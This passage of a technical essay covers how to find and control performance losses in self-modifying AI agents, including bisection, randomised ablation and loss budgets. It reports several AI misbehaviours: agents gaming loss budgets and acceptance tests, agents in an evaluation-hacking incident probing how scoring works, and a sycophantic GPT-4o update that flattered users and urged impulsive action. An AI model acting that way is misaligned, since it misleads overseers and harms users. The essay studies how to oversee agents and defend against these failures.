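| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default |
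| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions resumed after an hour or more |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The first change reduced how much the agent thought, because it sometimes thought for so long that its interface seemed frozen. Anthropic's evaluations had shown that the lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable. The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug made the software keep deleting it at every turn, so the agent lost track of why it had done things. The third change limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, which harmed coding in combination with other changes to the prompt.

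Together, the changes looked like one vague and inconsistent decline. Two of them were active from 26 March to 7 April, and none was active between 10 and 16 April. An overall average would also have diluted the effect of the bug, which affected only resumed sessions.

Anthropic began to investigate in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. An evaluation that starts every task in a fresh session would never trigger a bug that affects only resumed sessions. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, also made the bug hard to reproduce. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and finding the cause took more than a week.

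The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks they included. If it ran many, at least one of them could easily show a drop by chance, but a drop in both models makes that less likely.

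### Matching losses to changes by time and place

The quickest way to find possible causes is to list the changes made just before the decline, as Meta's FBDetect does, but in a system that changes constantly, this list is too long. Yan, Hsieh and colleagues point out in *Aegis* that some change almost always comes right before a spike in faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud. An investigator can shorten the list by also checking where the faults occur.

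Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe an Azure system that uses both clues. Azure has more than 300 software deployments a day, and each reaches different machines at different times. Gandalf counts a fault on a machine as a vote to blame every component recently deployed there. It counts the same fault as a veto for components deployed there soon afterwards, because a later deployment cannot have caused it. Votes fall into four windows: the first hour after a deployment, the first day, the first three days and the whole time since. The score for a deployment is

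score = Σ wᵢ × log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

where Pᵢ is the number of votes in window i and B is the number of vetoes from the three days before the deployment. The weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, because a fault soon after a deployment is more likely to be its result.

Suppose 10 faults follow a deployment within an hour, 14 within a day and 16 within three days, with none after that. The score is 19.5 if the same machines had 2 such faults in the three days before the deployment, but −15.6 if they had 9, because the fault was then already common.

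Gandalf then checks where the fault occurred. It calculates what share of the machines with the fault had received each deployment, and ignores any deployment whose share is below 80%. It selects the remaining deployment with the highest score as the likely cause, but gradually reduces the scores of older deployments so that new bugs aren't attributed to them. A separate classifier decides whether the damage is large enough to stop the deployment. The location check contributed a lot to Gandalf's precision, since Azure often deploys several components at about the same time.

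In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on customers' host machines, with a precision of 92.4%. Li and colleagues report a recall of 100% because no bad deployment caused a high-impact outage, but this doesn't count smaller misses. For the services that manage the cloud, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real problems. They report a recall of 99.8% for these services, but catching 37 problems and missing 2 gives a recall of 95% by the usual definition. The higher figure seems to be the share of all roughly 1,200 deployments in which Gandalf didn't miss a problem.

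The main weakness of this method is that it can blame a later change for a failure caused by an earlier one. Gandalf made this mistake after a faulty update deleted an important folder but caused no immediate faults. A later update to the guest operating system failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf blamed that update. The same could happen if an agent deleted a note from its memory on day 10 and added a tool that relied on that note on day 30.

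Aegis applies similar reasoning to changes that Azure makes to a whole region or zone at a time. This leaves far fewer places to compare, because Azure has millions of machines but only about 50 public regions. In a test on three components, precision and recall were both about 80%. Recall almost halved without the weights that encode engineers' knowledge of which components can cause which faults.

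When an agent gives everyone the same new version at once, its operator has even fewer places to compare, but can still compare types of task. *DynaHarness* (2026) describes a robot agent that had learned to put objects into a microwave. One kept change extended this skill to other surfaces, including the flat hob of a stove. In the next full evaluation, five groups of tasks lost a total of 79 successes, while no other group changed by more than one. All five involved placing an object on the hob, and stove tasks that only required turning a knob were unaffected. The cause was clear because the harm was large and confined to a few types of task. A loss of 0.1 points spread over all tasks is unlikely to produce such a clear pattern.

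### Bisection with noisy tests

If several changes remain suspect after the operator checks the records, the operator has to run experiments. Bisection tests the version from the middle of the suspect period. If that version already has the fault, the cause is in the first half of the period. Otherwise, it is in the second half. Each round halves the number of suspect changes, so 50 changes take about six rounds. Bisection only tests versions that have already run as a whole, so the operator doesn't need to be able to remove changes individually.

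The method assumes a single transition from good to bad. It also usually treats every change as equally suspect, but *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) found that this is wrong for ordinary bugs. In 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects, half of the bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of changes, on average across the projects. Placing each test where the bug was estimated to be equally likely on either side, instead of halfway through the list of changes, reduced the number of rounds by about a quarter. For a list of 50 changes, this would save one or two rounds, but only if recent changes are also the most likely cause of an agent's decline, and a slow decline gives no reason to think they are.

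Random results are a bigger problem because, in ordinary bisection, one unlucky run sends the search into the wrong half, and every later round searches there too. The blog post *bayesian bisection* (2024) describes the frustration of discovering such an error after days of tests and having little choice but to start again. Bayesian methods reduce this problem by keeping a probability for every suspected change and updating all the probabilities after each result.

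*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to software tests at Google that sometimes fail by chance. Suppose the original failure was caused by one of three changes or by chance, and each of these four possibilities starts at 25%. The test fails by chance 20% of the time, but always fails once the change that broke it is present. If the version with the first two changes fails, the probability rises to 42% for each of them and falls to 8% each for the third change and for chance. If it passes, the first two changes are ruled out, and the other two possibilities rise to 50% each. The algorithm next tests the version at which the cumulative probability reaches one half.

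Henderson and colleagues compared the new method with simple bisection on 13,600 test failures, about 40% of which had no culprit. When there was a culprit, the new method found it 97.5% of the time and bisection 96.1%. The new method had a much larger advantage when the failure was due to chance. The comparison may favour the new method, because the known answers came from a system that already used it and were then checked with extra reruns.

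Google's method relies on a passing test to prove that the culprit is absent. A single pass can't prove this for an agent whose success rate has fallen from 90% to 87%, because the agent still passes most tasks. Each round of the search therefore needs a large batch of tasks. Confirming the decline before looking for its cause is also sensible. The *Flake bisect* tool for V8, Google's JavaScript engine, first checks how reliably it can reproduce a failure, and stops if it can't do so with confidence.

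### Bisecting fifty changes

Suppose that on day 50 the operator of the running example has 50 suspects, and that one of them costs 3 points while the others do nothing. (A CUSUM monitor would have raised an alarm within about three days of such a drop, leaving only a few suspects. A list of 50 is more likely if nobody was monitoring the agent, or if it keeps dozens of changes a day.)

Detecting a 3-point loss takes about 1,570 runs per version, according to the earlier sample-size formula. Each round of bisection compares the middle version with the reference, so it takes about 3,100 runs, and six rounds take about 18,800. At 1,000 runs a day, the search takes about 19 days.

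Even then, the search ends at the correct change only about half the time, because all six rounds have to be right and each has an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it is there. Treating any measured loss above 1.5 points as real balances missed losses and false alarms better and raises the success rate to about 60%. A 95% success rate requires about 55,000 runs across the six rounds, or a little over 30,000 if every round reuses the same runs of the reference version.

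A Bayesian search could need much less data because it never discards earlier results. A rough calculation from information theory gives a total of about 4,000 runs, but this assumes the operator knows what the starting success rate was, how large the loss is, and that only one change is responsible.

If the last assumption is wrong, bisection can still identify one change as the cause. Suppose 50 changes each lower the score by 0.1 points. With a cut-off of 1.5 points, the search will tend to end near the 15th change, where the total loss passes 1.5 points. Removing that change would recover only 0.1 points, the same as removing any other. Before acting on the result, the operator should run the current version with and without the identified change on fresh tasks.

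### Removing changes one at a time

This check is a removal test, which Anthropic used to find the harmful line in its prompt. Its result is more useful than bisection's because it measures how much removing a change would improve the current version.

Testing many suspected changes by removing each one separately takes a large number of runs. To keep the chance of wrongly blaming any change at 5% across 50 tests, each test has to use a significance level of 0.1%, which requires a measured difference of 3.29 standard errors instead of 1.96. Detecting a 3-point loss with 80% power then takes about 111,000 runs in total, even if all the tests share one large sample of the current version.

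The search takes less work if an investigator first reads the changes and picks out likely culprits. Ding, Lu and colleagues did this in *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) for agents whose scaffolds had been tuned automatically. They wanted to explain gains, but the same method applies to declines. An analysis agent looked for shortcuts that worked only on the benchmark and disabled each with the smallest possible edit, and a person checked its work. The drop in score after disabling the shortcuts showed how much of the gain came from overfitting. One scaffold for household tasks had turned into 503 lines of fixed rules that never called the language model.

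Across the 21 settings with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain. Ding and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds, because removal can't measure a shortcut that nobody noticed or that is too entangled with useful code to disable. The analysis may have missed such shortcuts in two settings with real software bugs, where it found no overfitting but the tuned scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Noise in the held-out scores could also explain this.

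A removal test also doesn't recreate what would have happened without the change. If the agent made a change on day 12 and then spent a month adapting its other instructions to it, removing that change on day 50 could do harm even if keeping it had been a mistake.

### Switching changes on and off at random

Removing changes one at a time is inefficient because each run provides evidence about only one change. An operator can instead switch every change on or off at random for each run, with equal probability. To estimate the effect of a change, the operator compares the success rates of the runs with and without it. The other 49 changes are on about equally often in both groups, so their effects roughly cancel out. A regression that includes all 50 changes estimates every effect together and corrects for the small remaining imbalances.

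With N runs in all, each change is on in about N/2 of them, and the standard error of its estimated effect is √(4p(1−p)/N). At the 0.1% level, 80% power requires a true loss of 3.29 + 0.84 = 4.13 standard errors, so

N ≈ 4 × 4.13² × p(1−p) / δ²

For a loss δ of 3 points from 90%, this gives about 6,800 runs, or a week of evaluation. These runs test all 50 changes at once, so they can identify each harmful change even if there are two or three, whereas bisection looks for only one.

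| Method | Runs to find one 3-point loss among 50 changes | Chance of finding it | Changes must be separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection, 3,100 runs a round | 18,800 | about 60% | no |
| Bisection, larger batches | 55,000 | 95% | no |
| Removing changes one at a time | 111,000 | 80% | yes |
| Random on-off design | 6,800 | 80% | yes |

The estimated loss from a flagged change will often be too high. At 6,800 runs, the standard error is 0.73 points, and the test flags a change only if its measured loss is at least 2.4 points. A change that causes a 1-point loss has about a 3% chance of being flagged, and if it is, its measured loss will be more than twice the true loss. A removal test on fresh tasks gives a less biased estimate.

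Switching off half the changes also produces versions that never existed, and some of these may not work. To stay closer to the current version, the operator can keep each change on 90% of the time, so that a typical run lacks only five. This raises the number of runs needed to about 19,000, because each change is off in only 10% of them.

### When every change does a little harm

In the running example as first described, each of the 50 changes causes a drop of about 0.1 points. By the same formula, the random design would need about 6.1 million runs to identify one of them, which would take 17 years at 1,000 runs a day. It is therefore impractical to test whether any single change contributed to the decline.

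The operator can still judge the changes in groups. If the 50 changes form five groups of ten, and the random design switches whole groups on and off, each group accounts for a 1-point drop and about 42,000 runs are enough. With two groups of 25, each accounting for a 2.5-point drop, about 5,500 runs are enough.

Changes should be grouped by a plausible cause of the decline, such as the part of the scaffold they affect. In a study of Qwen Code, Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that drops in quality most often accompanied changes to the code that communicates with the language model or manages its context, while changes to security and extensions were usually harmless. The study compared whole releases, which contained about 14 commits on average, so these associations are a reason to test a group but not evidence against any particular change.

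If the memory edits caused 4 of the 5 points of decline, the operator can remove them all without knowing which were worst. If every group caused about the same decline, the problem is more likely to be the agent's proposals in general or an acceptance test that passes slightly harmful changes.

### Changes that interact

So far, we have assumed that each change has a fixed effect regardless of the others. Suppose two changes, A and B, together lower the score by 3 points. Each might lower it by 1.5 points. They might be harmful only in combination, for example if A makes the agent check every answer and B makes each check very slow. Or either might lower it by the full 3 points alone, for example if both hide the same useful tool.

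| How the 3 points arise | Loss from adding A alone to the reference | Gain from removing A alone | Average loss from A in the random design | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each change costs 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the combination is harmful | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Either change is enough | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When either of two changes is enough to cause the full decline, removing them one at a time does not improve performance, because the other change still causes all of it. If the two changes are harmful only in combination, removing either one recovers the entire loss, so each seems to account for all of it.

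The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how players in a game should share their joint winnings, is a common way to divide such a loss. It imagines adding the changes to the reference version in every possible order, and gives each change the average loss that occurs when it is added. Writing L for the loss from a set of changes, with two changes this is

Shapley value of A = ½ × L(A) + ½ × [L(A and B) − L(B)]

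The Shapley value divides the blame fairly in the sense that the shares always add up to the total loss and two changes with identical effects get equal shares. But averaging over the orders discards the information that identifies the cause, so A gets 1.5 points in every row of the table. The operator can't use that score to decide what to remove, because removing either change repairs everything if only the combination is harmful, but removing just one achieves nothing if either is enough to cause the whole loss.

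To tell these cases apart, the operator has to compare all four combinations of A and B, which is called a factorial design. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tests an agent this way, with all eight combinations of three tools. Each extra change doubles the number of combinations, so 50 changes have about 10¹⁵. In *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, Baltes and Treude (2026) plan to test five additions to a coding agent with 16 of the 32 combinations. These 16 are enough to estimate each addition's average effect and every interaction between two additions, if interactions among three or more are negligible.

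Fifty changes form 1,225 pairs. Finding one pair that causes a 3-point loss only in combination takes about 39,000 runs, because an interaction estimate has twice the standard error of a single-effect estimate and the correction for multiple tests is stricter. The operator can save runs by first looking for changes with a high average loss, since each member of the pair causes an average loss of 1.5 points in the random design. Finding these changes takes about 27,000 runs, after which the operator tests the four combinations of the two.

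There is weak evidence of interactions in real scaffolds. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, let an agent improve a coding scaffold, then added its new memory, tools, control code and prompt separately to the original scaffold. The memory, tools and control code raised the score by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, and the prompt lowered it by 2.3. These changes add up to 8.8 points, but the complete new scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues think several components caused the same redundant checks. However, the benchmark had only 89 tasks, so each of these differences probably has a standard error of several points, and the 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

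Some changes can't be switched independently. If change 30 edits a function that change 12 created, change 30 can't be on while change 12 is off. The operator can then test three states: neither change, change 12 alone, and both. This shows what change 30 adds to change 12, but not what it would have done without it. If dependencies connect most of the changes, bisection may be the only practical method, because it uses versions that already worked.

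### What to record beforehand

The experiment that uses the fewest resources requires changes that an operator can switch off individually, which is hard to arrange after the changes have been made. Lin and colleagues keep each type of component in separate files and save every logical edit as its own commit, so they can undo one without touching the rest. An operator can also give each change a switch and record which earlier changes it depends on. If an agent rewrites its whole prompt every day, the operator can't switch off individual changes, because each rewrite mixes many of them together.

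Lin and colleagues also require the agent to predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it may break. The agent was right about 34% of the fixes it predicted, about five times the rate for random guesses, but only 12% of the failures it predicted. It also predicted only 11% of the failures that occurred. An agent's forecasts are therefore a poor guide to which change did harm, though they can help explain a gain.

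Gandalf depends on updates reaching different places at different times, which staggered release ensures. In one case Li and colleagues describe, a team dismissed Gandalf's warning about an update because they thought the faults were unrelated to it. When the same faults appeared in the next group of regions to receive the update, the team found a bug in its code. If all regions had received the update at once, there would have been no second group to confirm the pattern.

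An agent's operator can also assign changes at random. For example, each new change could apply to a random half of tasks for its first 14 days. About 14 changes would then be on trial at any time, each with its own random assignment, in a continuous on-off design. At 1,000 tasks a day, each trial would compare 7,000 tasks with the change to 7,000 without it. That is enough to detect a loss of 1.4 points with 80% power at the 5% level, compared with about 4 points for a one-day comparison of two versions. The drawback is that good changes take two weeks to reach all tasks.

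The log has to record every change that could affect the results, including those the agent didn't make. Aegis once identified the wrong component as the cause because it had no record of deployments of the faulty one, and incomplete logs caused one of Gandalf's two misses. In the Claude Code case, unrelated experiments affected whether the bug appeared. For each run, the operator should therefore store the date, the task, the result, the exact version of the language model, and the active changes and experiments.

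Researchers rarely publish the exact versions, run dates and full records of their experiments with coding agents. Baltes and Treude used language models to analyse 325 such experiments from 146 papers. Only 15 came with the exact version of every scaffold, 5 with the dates of the runs, and 31 with full records of every attempt. Some of the missing details may be in linked code, which the analysis did not cover.

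## How a loss budget can be gamed

An operator who accepts that some kept changes will do harm can set a loss budget, such as 5 points below the reference version's 90% success rate. The operator intends this as a limit, but it can become a target. If the agent also has to cut costs, for example, lowering the success rate may make runs cheaper, and the cheapest version within the budget will probably succeed on about 85% of tasks. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes the general problem, often called Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

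### Selection without intent

A loss budget can fail even if the agent never tries to get around it. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes. Twenty lower success by 5 points on the tasks in the acceptance test, twenty do as much damage to something the test doesn't measure, and sixty do nothing. A greedy gate that tests each version on 1,000 tasks rejects nearly all of the first group but keeps almost half of the rest. About ten of the roughly 39 changes it keeps do harm that the test doesn't measure, so the operator's account shows no loss.

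Smaldino and McElreath describe a similar process in science. Weak methods produce publishable results faster, and labs that publish more train more researchers, who copy their methods. In their simulation no scientist cheats, but selection for output still makes methods worse, and replicating published results only slows the decline. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it did not rise over six decades despite repeated calls for larger studies. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the expense of large studies could also explain the low power.

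*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed 145 modifications by the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Each modification was prompted by one randomly chosen failed task. The modifications repaired that task 8.3% of the time and the agent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time, so there was no sign that the agent fixed the failure it had studied more often than others. The paper also simulated edits with an average effect of zero, in a system that favoured high scorers. The median best score was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. The simulation's settings came from the same runs, so the match shows only that selection could explain the rise. If selection can raise a score without well-aimed edits, it can probably also accumulate unmeasured harm without any intent.

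Stronger selection does not always make this worse. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), choosing the highest scorers still helps if extreme values are more common in the true quality than in the measurement error, but stricter selection can lower the true quality if they are more common in the error.

### Allowances that reset

If the operator allows a loss of 1 point a month instead of 5 points in total, an agent that loses 0.03 points a day stays within the limit every month but loses about 11 points in a year. A budget that restarts with every release has the same fault. The operator can prevent this by counting all losses toward one total, measured against the fixed reference version, and restoring the budget only when measured performance recovers. If the reference has to change, the operator can use a bridge test to carry the old losses over.

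An error budget that renews itself is easier to justify than a loss budget that does, because a wrong decision last year doesn't make the next one more likely, while a point of success lost last year is still missing today. Under BAC, the approval policy by Feng and colleagues, the allowance spent on a test returns once the test leaves the window of recent steps. Without this, the policy would eventually have too little allowance left to approve anything.

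Renewal still weakens the guarantee. Lonkar numbers all tests in a single sequence and gives later tests stricter error levels. The numbering never restarts, even after a rollback or a change in how the agent makes proposals. If an operator restarted it every ten tests, the permitted chance of a false acceptance over 100 tests could rise from 5% to as much as 47%.

### One change counted as many

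The effect of a limit on each change depends on what counts as one change. If the limit is a loss of 1 point, a rewrite that loses 4 points fails, but the same rewrite split into five parts that lose 0.8 points each passes. Noise makes the problem worse. A single change that loses 2 points passes a greedy gate with 1,000 tasks about 7% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.14 points. If the agent makes the same change in twenty steps that lose 0.1 points each, about nine of them pass, and the expected loss is 0.9 points.

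This can easily happen by accident, because saving every edit separately is good practice for attribution. The remedy is again to measure the total loss from the reference version, which doesn't depend on how many steps the agent took.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case of such a decline in an agent that wrote rules for itself after failures. When earlier sessions were available for replay, a separate program kept a rule only if it helped with the failure and no replayed session got worse by 5 points or more on any measure. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The agent began 1.7 points ahead of an unmodified copy and ended 1.6 points behind. Another check replayed stored sessions under all the rules together, but it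 flagged only drops of at least 5 points in a single session, so it could not detect a small loss spread over many tasks.

The evidence for this decline is moderate. The p-value was 0.022, but this run was one of five for which Tayebati and colleagues had such data, and there is about a 10% chance that at least one of five runs would have a p-value that low by luck.

### Gains that pay for losses

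A single overall score lets gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. He found that a typical edit by the Darwin Gödel Machine repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, for a net gain of one. Some of these reversals are due to chance, but a net score would hide them even if they were all real. In experiments by Tayebati and colleagues, replay tests rejected 383 rules, 211 of which had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that worked before. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. The true number may be higher, because each test replayed at most two sessions chosen to protect existing behaviour.

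The remedy is to set a separate limit for each quality the operator is unwilling to trade away. Lonkar gives each measured capability its own margin and treats requirements, such as limits on data access and tool permissions, as pass or fail. No gain in task success can make up for failing a requirement. Rare disasters also need their own limit, because they hardly affect an average. If the agent deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 tasks, its success rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points.

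Separate limits reject more harmless changes. With a margin of 4 points and 1,000 runs of each version, a harmless change passes one non-inferiority test about 85% of the time, but it passes all five of five such tests with independent errors only 44% of the time. Restoring the 85% pass rate takes about 1,600 runs of each version per quality. The operator also has to choose the protected qualities before seeing any results, because otherwise they could easily leave out the one that got worse.

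### Counts that grow without progress

Some rules limit the share of kept changes that are bad. An agent can lower that share by making fewer bad changes or by making more changes that achieve nothing. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer could alternate between two versions that are each an acceptable update to the other.

For example, version A might have a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 80%, and version B the reverse. With a margin of 5 points, a switch in either direction improves one measure and keeps the loss on the other within the margin, so a gate that compares each proposal only with the current version can approve every switch. If the rule permits one bad approval in ten, twenty such switches allow two more bad approvals without improving the product.

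This is why Feng and colleagues' ratio counts benchmarks instead of approvals. Neither A nor B can pass the superiority test against the other, so switching between them adds no benchmarks. The TRUST gate lacks this protection, so an agent that often rewords its prompt to no effect will gradually face easier tests.

Counting only proven improvements makes it hard for a slowly improving system to earn any allowance. In Feng and colleagues' simulation of a model retrained on growing data, their benchmark-based policy often found at most one new benchmark within a window, so it earned back little allowance and behaved much like the stricter BAC policy.

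### An evaluator that favours new versions

All of these accounts depend on correct scores. If a language model grades the agent's work, a change in the agent's style can raise its score without improving the work. Graders can also score the agent too low. In early tests by Tayebati and colleagues, the graders wrongly penalised the agent for using the tools that gave it access to its own rules. This affected 14% of the sampled explanations, and clearer instructions reduced it to 0.17%.

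In the running example, even a small bias would hide the decline. If every kept change made the evaluator overstate the success rate by another 0.1 points, the measured rate would stay at 90% while the true rate fell to 85% in 50 days.

Lonkar's remedy is to calibrate the evaluator separately for each proposed change. The operator scores an extra sample of tasks with both the evaluator and a trusted procedure, such as an exact test or a panel of people. The difference shows how much the evaluator is biased towards the new version, and the operator subtracts the highest plausible value of this bias from the measured gain.

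Lonkar tested this in a simulation with 3,000 campaigns per condition and ten proposed changes per campaign. Each change was equally likely to raise the true score by 0.25 or lower it by 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a change had to show a gain of at least 0.05, after allowing for sampling error. The uncorrected rule ignored the evaluator's bias.

| Evaluator bias | Average measured effect of a harmful change | Campaigns that kept a harmful change, uncorrected rule | Same, calibrated rule |
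|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 2,997 | 0 |

The last row follows almost directly from the settings, because a bias of 0.25 lifts harmful changes well above the threshold. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful change, so the uncorrected rule probably failed in every campaign where it could. The count was 2,997 whether each sample had 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 observations, so more data didn't help.

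Calibration takes a lot of fresh data. With 5,000 observations per sample, the calibrated rule kept only 53 to 76% of the good changes, depending on the bias. With 20,000 per sample, it kept all of them, but the design uses two samples for each of two measures, so each change requires 80,000 observations. At 1,000 tasks a day, evaluating one change would take 80 days, even though the simulated effects were at least a hundred times larger than the 0.1-point losses in the running example.

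In this stylised simulation, Lonkar chose the effects and gave every change in a condition the same bias. Calibration failed when the evaluator's bias was 0.25 on the audit tasks but only 0.05 on the calibration tasks, and the calibrated rule kept a harmful change in all 3,000 campaigns. An exact test of success, where one exists, avoids both the cost and this risk.

### Tasks and records outside the agent's reach

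Selecting changes by their scores biases those scores upward, so an operator should not use them to measure how much of the budget is left. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias in language models that rewrote their own instructions and reused one small set of tasks for selection. With 16 tasks, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than on 600 other tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. An overstatement of 13 points would turn a real loss of 5 points into a reported gain of 8.

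Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring the first and the latest instructions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used to test proposals. A single estimate was still typically off by about 5.7 points, which is too imprecise for a 5-point budget, so an operator needs more than 64 such tasks.

ZayxShawn points out that fresh tasks with known answers can be hard to get. The operator in the running example could reserve 100 of each day's 1,000 tasks for audits and hide the individual results from the agent. After 30 days, the operator could run the current and reference versions on these 3,000 tasks. If the two versions disagree on 6% of tasks, this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 1.3 points. Once the agent uses an audit result to revise a change, Lonkar requires new tasks to test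 the revised version.

The agent also must not be able to edit the account itself. In Tayebati and colleagues' system, the agent could propose rules but had no tools for changing the evaluator, the gate, the stored test sessions or the record of why each rule passed. Access to the scoring code matters too, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a hacking incident at OpenAI seemed mainly motivated by learning how an evaluation was scored.

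Tayebati and colleagues assumed that the agent would not try to get around these restrictions, so their experiments don't show how well the separation would work if it did. Their whole system cost 1.72 times as much to run as the unmodified agent and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent had to wait for an evaluation after every turn. An operator who checks the account once a day would avoid most of that waiting.

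### Whether strict accounting stops useful work

The main objection to such controls is that they block improvements along with harm, and good evidence supports this for controls on individual changes. Hu and Tang compared several acceptance rules with a greedy gate over whole runs, using 16 tasks for selection. On a question-sorting task, a standard significance test lost 7.4 points of improvement with a small model and 12.3 with a larger one. A rule that adjusted its threshold using earlier data ended an average of 2.1 points behind the greedy gate, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1. A rule that confirmed each winner on a second set of tasks ended 1.6 points behind, which could be chance. None of the rules clearly did better than the greedy gate.

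A limit on total loss is much less restrictive because it lets the operator use a lenient gate, accept some harmful changes and intervene only if the losses outweigh the gains. Suppose the operator compares the current version with the reference on 1,000 paired tasks a day, which gives a standard error of 0.77 points. To be confident that the true loss is below 5 points, the operator stops accepting changes once the measured loss exceeds 3.5 points. An agent that is no worse than the reference would almost never show a loss that large by chance.

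One unlucky day is enough to reach the limit, so the agent in the running example would typically reach it after about four weeks, at a true loss of 2.7 points, with almost half of the budget unused. With 4,000 tasks a day, the agent would typically reach it after 40 days, at a true loss of 4 points. The operator can therefore make the account less strict by measuring more precisely, without permitting a larger loss.

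This reply is weaker for separate limits, because they do block some changes that would be worthwhile overall. An operator can block fewer of these changes by setting limits only on the few qualities that must not be traded away. Lonkar also recommends recording whether a rejected change was shown to be harmful or the evidence was inconclusive. The operator keeps the current version in both cases, but can test an inconclusive change again on fresh tasks.

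## Whether an aggregate metric can trigger rollback automatically

An aggregate metric such as the daily success rate can safely trigger an automatic pause on new changes. A rollback is riskier because it discards good changes along with bad ones and can cause new faults. Automatic rollback works best for a large, sudden drop that follows a single recent change. It works badly for slow declines and not at all for harm the metric doesn't measure.

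### What an average hides

Suppose the operator in the running example rolls back whenever the success rate falls by 3 percentage points. If one group of users submits 3% of the tasks and all of those tasks start failing, the overall rate would drop only from 90% to 87.3%, which would not trigger a rollback.

A rise in an aggregate score can also hide losses on individual tasks. *SAGE* (2026) measured the share of previously solved tasks that an agent failed after a change was kept. With DeepSeek-V4 and a simple gate for deciding which changes to keep, the share was 36.5% on a mathematics benchmark and 16.6% on spreadsheet tasks, though some of these failures may have been due to chance. A stricter gate, which compared results task by task and applied a statistical test, reduced both figures to zero and led to a higher final score in mathematics (48.8% against 34.2%).

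One remedy is a separate floor for each category of task. *ESCROW* (2026) keeps a change only if, in every category c,

pass rate of the new version in c ≥ (1 − ε) × pass rate of the original version in c

With ε at 5%, a category that started at 90% must stay at 85.5% or above. Noise alone can push a category of 20 tasks below that floor, because three or more tasks will fail about a third of the time even when the true rate is still 90%. With ten such categories, at least one would be below its floor in 98% of evaluations. An automatic rollback with these floors would undo earlier work almost every day, while an acceptance test that is too strict only blocks progress.

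A loss on old tasks isn't always harmful. In a trading example from *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the agent needed new instructions after a change in a relation that earlier tasks relied on. Two of its three proposals did better on the new task but worse on one earlier task, and the third did worse on the new task. A gate that limited regressions rejected all three.

Floors and weights can only protect qualities that somebody measures. The best-known failure of this kind is an update to ChatGPT.

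### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

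The combined model generally looked good on OpenAI's own evaluations and did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and OpenAI looked at aggregate measures such as ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process covered it. OpenAI gave the good metrics more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called a mistake.

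The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the service had to stay stable.

An automatic rollback based on user ratings would probably not have helped, because training had pushed the new model towards good ratings. The rule might also have triggered after OpenAI restored the old model, if users gave its less flattering answers lower ratings. OpenAI also spent longer recognising that it needed a rollback (about three days) than carrying it out (one day).

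OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The new tests should catch a repeat of this fault. The commitment matters more for faults that nobody has thought to measure, because it allows OpenAI to stop a release over a tester's vague doubt.

### Planting known faults

A tripwire is a rule that acts automatically when a metric crosses a threshold. An operator can learn what it misses by planting faults of known size in a copy of the system and counting how many trigger it.

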